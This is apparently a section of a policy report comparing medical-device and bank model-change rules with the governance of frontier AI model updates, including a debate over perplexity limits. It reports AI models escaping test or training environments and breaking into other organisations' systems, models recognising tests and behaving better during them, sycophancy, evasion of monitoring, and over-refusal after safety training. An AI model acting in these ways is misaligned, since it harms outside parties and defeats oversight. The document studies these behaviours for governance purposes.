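Tests are not the only protection, because a nurse reads the triage assistant's advice and a bank employee edits the draft replies. The Federal Reserve accepts that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and suggests that users monitor performance and supplement a model's output with other information. Users have also noticed some failures. They spotted the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, and complained about Claude Code after several kinds of automated test had missed its problems.

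Those problems affected many conversations and were fairly easy to see, but a modest rise in a serious error is harder to notice. Suppose a nurse sees one emergency each working day, about 250 a year, and an update doubles the share that the triage assistant misses from 2% to 4%. The nurse would see about ten missed emergencies a year instead of five, and could easily put the difference down to chance. The manufacturer could detect the same change within a few days if 200 nurses promptly reported every miss. Human review is therefore much better at finding regressions when someone collects and counts the errors.

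Reviewers also need to see the right outputs. Morrison Foerster explains that the OCC distinguishes a "human-in-the-loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a "human-on-the-loop", who monitors the system and can step in. The bank has a human in the loop for draft replies but at most a human on the loop for category labels, which go straight into its case-management software. An employee can correct a bad reply but may never open a fraud complaint that the assistant has marked as routine.

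Software is not yet good at picking out the answers that people should check. On one set of multiple-choice exam questions, Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence to rank its answers by how likely they were to be negative flips. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the rankings scored 0.82 to 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly, but 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. The lower scores are more realistic because a clinic doesn't know in advance which of the old model's answers are right.

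Incident reports have similar limits. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not announce that it had found the causes until more than a month after the first fault began. The FDA's adverse-event reports can also miss a gradual decline.

Regular review of random samples, which the FDA is considering, doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. If clinicians reviewed 200 of the triage assistant's conversations each month, they would have an 18% monthly chance of seeing an error that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations. Over a year the chance would rise to 91%, but by then the vendor might have replaced the model.

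## What do these rules suggest for governing frontier model updates?

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer usually decides whether an update is large enough to need a new assessment, much as a device manufacturer or a bank does. None of the laws and company policies described below requires the developer to wait for outside approval.

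### What makes a developer assess an updated model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

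OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and must update it when something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting those risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must complete the new assessment before release. They must also update the reports on each company's most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities have not changed.

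California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

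Neither New York nor California has defined how much modification is substantial. In New York, a developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California has the same requirement for large developers, which the law firm ZwillGen defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies therefore set their own threshold for disclosure, but they must then follow it, because they have to comply with the framework they publish, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

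New York may end up with a clearer definition. Its governor signed the original act in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the New York Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so its staff know the problem of deciding when a model change is material. In California, by contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the final bill dropped the attorney general's power to revise the law's definitions and left the state's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature.

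The companies' own frameworks have moved away from numerical triggers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The February 2026 version relies more on regular risk reports. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each one.

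| Source | Trigger | What the developer does | Who outside sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Weaker reasons for accepting the risks; six months for the most capable models | Reassesses the model and updates its report | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Publishes a transparency report; large developers add a summary of their risk assessment | The public |
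| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new or substantially modified model | Publishes a transparency report, with more duties for large developers | The public |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Three to six months; a significantly more capable model | Publishes a risk report, or explains how the new model changes the last one | The public, and outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A new frontier model; a change in deployment that makes earlier findings inapplicable | Tests capabilities and safeguards; an internal group advises company leaders | The public sees a summary |
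| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A first release; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Carries out a risk assessment | The public sees a summary |

The US government has its own tests, but companies choose whether to take part. In May 2026, several developers agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, and an executive order of 2 June set up pre-release review, according to the consultancy EY. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post by Goryachev (2026), reports that under the resulting framework a company can submit an advanced model up to 30 days before release, and that the capability threshold is classified.

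A trigger based on the size of a change works only if the developer measures from a fixed point. Suppose a developer releases four updates, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No single update comes near the fourfold increase that triggered Anthropic's old rule. Measured from the last full assessment, however, the increase is 3.4 times by the third update and 5.1 times by the fourth, which would have triggered the rule. The FDA likewise tells manufacturers to compare each device with the version it last cleared.

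These rules mostly concern catastrophes. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic would probably not have required a new report under California's law, even if the model had been large enough to qualify. None of the rules in the table offers much help to a deployer worried about missed heart attacks or fraud complaints.

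### A pre-agreed envelope of changes

Several researchers have proposed borrowing rules from medicine. *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for FDA-style oversight of foundation models, in which developers would have to prove safety and regulators would examine evidence throughout a model's life. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell, responded that approval rules would fit frontier models badly if simply copied, because the product is difficult to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. Both works mainly address whether models should need a regulator's approval at all, leaving open whether the narrower rules for handling changes could be useful without it.

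The FDA's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one part of that machinery. The Code of Practice already contains something like it, because a developer has fewer duties if it can show that a new model is as safe as one it has already assessed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes another version, in which developers would agree on shared limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

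The FDA's practice of setting pass marks before anyone sees the results would carry over well to frontier models. So would withholding any version that fails and comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. For example, a developer could promise that no minor update would exceed the last fully assessed model's rate of answering harmful requests by more than a stated margin.

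The FDA's change-control plans mostly set minimum performance levels, such as a minimum sensitivity, but a plan for a frontier model also needs upper limits on some abilities. A new version that is much better at finding security flaws in software would meet every minimum, yet it would need examination because of that improvement. The plan would have to specify which abilities trigger a stop and which safeguards would allow the developer to continue.

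The other difficulty is that the FDA permits only a limited number of specific changes, none of which may alter the device's intended use, while frontier developers often update a model to give it new abilities. An envelope is therefore more promising for small releases between major models, where the developer expects behaviour to stay roughly the same. A newly pretrained model would nearly always fall outside it.

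Any envelope also gives the developer a reason to describe its work as falling inside it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) met this problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* when they tried to define which uses of computing power count as improving AI's capabilities. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count too much than too little. EU rules for banks' capital models treat doubtful cases the same way.

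Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses very little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for slowing down the whole field but would be a mistake in a rule on updates. Anthropic needed almost no computing power to add the instruction that made Claude Code's answers shorter and worse.

### Review in proportion to consequences

Banks decide how thoroughly to validate a model partly by how much business depends on it. The frontier laws take a similar approach, using computing power and the developer's revenue as rough proxies. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act has two tiers and places the most significant obligations on large developers. The Code of Practice also lets developers use lighter tests at intermediate points and save the full assessment for bigger steps.

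The computing power used to train a model is easy to check, but it is a weaker guide to what the model can do than it used to be. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the limit of what developers can achieve by scaling up pretraining alone, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If progress comes from other methods, the paper argues, regulators will face a more diffuse field and will need more transparency and other points of control. A threshold based on the number of computing operations would catch a large model that behaves much like its predecessor, and could miss further training that uses little computing power but changes a model substantially.

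A bank's method is better in principle because it starts from the consequences. The bank in the earlier example knew that it used its loan model to decide $6 billion of lending a year. A frontier developer can count its users, but it can't quantify what they might do with a new ability. It could use a cruder scale based on the worst plausible use of the model, how many people have access to it and what it can do without supervision. On that scale, giving an existing model access to a company's email or payment systems might deserve more scrutiny than a new set of weights. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this, since a significant change in how the company deploys a model can trigger a new assessment.

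### Independent challenge

Effective challenge requires independent reviewers at AI companies, just as it does at banks. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" that many banks use. The teams that build a product manage its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and internal auditors check both.

The companies have since promised an arrangement much like it. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump on 29 September 2026 in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers:

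- controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

An auditor could use this structure to review every change from the past year, including those the developer had called minor, and check whether the developer's own criteria justified that label. This would help with the trigger failures that also occur at banks and device manufacturers.

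The accord has less force than even the weakened bank guidance, though. It creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms similarly. By contrast, a bank that ignores its reviewers may still have to explain itself to an examiner with legal powers. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), but it could hardly follow every update from six companies.

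Finding reviewers would be harder too. Thousands of people can judge a credit model, because universities teach the methods and banks all use similar ones. Relatively few people outside the leading companies have worked on a frontier model, and many of them used to work for one of those companies or hope to.

### Notice to those downstream

The EU already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on them. The US General Services Administration's contract clause goes further, giving government buyers both notice of a new model and time to test it. Either approach could become a general rule without agreement about catastrophic risk.

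A transparency report under SB 53 cannot replace notice. It must include details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the developer may publish it on the day of release. The bank would then learn about its new model at the same time as everyone else. The report also describes the model only in general terms, so the triage assistant's manufacturer would not learn from it that the new version sends more patients to emergency care.

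Notice of an update works for devices and banks because recipients can act on it, for example by running old complaints through the new version. It doesn't protect someone whose computer an attacker breaks into with a model's help. It can do harm when the update closes a security hole, since attackers may read the announcement too. A sensible rule would let the developer fix such a hole first and tell its customers the details later.

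### A confidential file for regulators

The Code of Practice has a broader version of the FDA's proposed Foundation Model Device Master File, because signatories send their model reports to the AI Office and can withhold sensitive parts from the public. California protects a narrower set of documents. It exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

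A confidential file would carry over to frontier models better than most of the other ideas, because details of a model's training are very valuable to competitors and a full account of its dangerous abilities could help criminals. The file would be most useful for updates if it recorded every release in order, including what changed, how it was tested and why the developer called the change minor or major. A regulator investigating an incident could then find out which version was running and what the developer knew at the time.

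In medicine, a reviewer reads the file because a manufacturer has applied to sell a device. A frontier developer makes no such application, so its file might sit unread until after an accident, when it would mostly help to assign blame. The AI Office receives updates directly and could compare them, if it has the staff. New York's regulator could perhaps write a similar duty into its rules.

### Where the comparison breaks down

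The FDA can check whether a device still does its job, but a frontier model has no single job, and its developer cannot list everything customers will do with it. The manufacturer of a chest X-ray reader can collect 1,000 X-rays and measure what matters most. A frontier model's developer might run thousands of tests on coding, law and chemistry and still leave out the task a particular hospital depends on. Carpenter and Ezell's point about defining the product applies most strongly to frontier models, and it is a good argument for leaving the detailed tests to deployers, who at least know what their own products are for.

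A medical device's errors also fall mainly on its patients, while misuse of a frontier model can harm people who have never used it. This makes monitoring after release less effective, because a nurse who sees a bad recommendation has good reason to report it, but a criminal who gets useful help from a model will not. A regulator that counted complaints might therefore mistake an update that made misuse easier for an improvement.

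Nobody can write a test for an ability they have not thought of. Frontier developers face this problem much more often than the manufacturer in the FDA's intensive-care example, which met it once. Measurements are also becoming less reliable. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November that models' skills relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

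A model can cause harm before release. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. The FDA's rules would start too late because they are built around sale. Bank rules fit better because they cover loan models that a bank uses but never sells, and they call for validation before the bank relies on the output. California has taken a step in this direction by requiring large developers to review the risks before using a frontier model extensively inside the company.

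Finally, a frontier model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Regulators have already seen this in cars, when Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A language model might learn to do this without engineers intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test.

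A model that recognises tests can require much larger ones. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see about one failure in 10,000 conversations. To be 95% confident that the real rate was below one in 1,000, they would need about 30,000 test conversations without a failure, ten times as many as for a product that cannot recognise tests. They would also need to know the 90% figure, which they probably would not. Shadow running makes the test harder to recognise, but does not help with rare or dangerous requests that hardly ever turn up.

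### Slow approval and urgent fixes

The main worry about stricter rules is that they would delay safety improvements. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about a day, while even the FDA's fairly quick review of Apple's change-control plan took almost three months. If a frontier developer had to wait that long to repair a model with hundreds of millions of users, the rule would do more harm than most of the updates it was meant to stop.

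The FDA's questions for software changes suggest a partial answer, because they exempt pure security fixes and returns to the cleared specification. A frontier rule could let developers restore an old version or fix a security flaw immediately, then report full test results within a week or two. But it could not exempt everything a developer calls a safety fix, because training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. For the triage assistant, those might include a question about an overdose.

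Politics has already kept reviews short. Fortune (2026) reported that a longer review window in the June order might have looked too burdensome for a fast-moving industry. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he feared the text would hinder America's lead over China. Thirty days still allows a lot of automated testing, since a developer can run tens of thousands of test conversations in a day, but it leaves much less time for experts to read the answers and for evaluators to test again after finding a problem.

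Critics also expect such rules to favour large firms, since a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Hypothetically, if each assessment cost $2 million and a developer needed five a year, the $10 million bill would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. The state laws reduce the problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and few small firms can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations anyway. The worry is more serious for companies that build on frontier models, such as a small device manufacturer that has to revalidate its product each time a vendor retires a version.

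### The dispute over a numerical limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that might settle some of these questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of N tokens, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. The measure depends on the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln p over all tokens

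Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the log-perplexity of a newly pretrained model its pretraining loss.

Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on 22 November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. This means perplexity fell by roughly 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

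Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did offer evidence that acting alone hurts a company. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

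Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that the measure has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives the comparison he used:

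| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's, and that much of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own graph supports Kaplan. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the graph shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

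Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity score without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z that appears in the text, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable.

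A milder trick would be to add a meaningless token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to always give it half the probability. This would halve the probability of every real token and add ln 2 (about 0.69) to the loss. At the 2026 pace of progress, that would hide more than four years of improvement. The developer's software could then discard the token and recover the original predictions. An auditor would easily spot this version, but Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler ones exist. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

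Bank supervisors have to watch for deliberately understated risk, because a lower risk estimate can reduce the capital a bank needs. Medical regulators rarely face this problem, because device manufacturers want high scores. A developer under a perplexity limit would, like a bank, have a reason to understate, in this case by making its model look less capable than it is.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection is serious if perplexity is the only limit, but it would matter less if developers also had to meet limits on the finished model.

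Pachocki had acknowledged some of the problems, including advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. Part of that difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 600, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their losses per token are 0.60 and 0.75, so the second looks worse. Regulators could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all companies.

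They are more worried about an "overhang", in which companies would keep finding better training methods without using them while a limit held, then could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. They still support the proposal because they think the delay would be worth having, people would probably notice blatant cheating, and the companies could add other measures later.

A perplexity limit resembles the EU's percentage thresholds for bank models, and would also miss changes that don't affect perplexity. OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of GPT-4o to changes made after pretraining, so measuring the pretraining loss would not have revealed the problem. A rule for frontier models could borrow the EU's other method, a list of changes that always need permission, and require a new assessment after any large round of reinforcement learning.

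Kaplan would add three measurements to pretraining loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These cover much of what pretraining loss misses, although the ability to evade monitoring will be difficult to measure in a model that does it well. A bank could not use any of the three to check whether the next version still recognises a fraud complaint.
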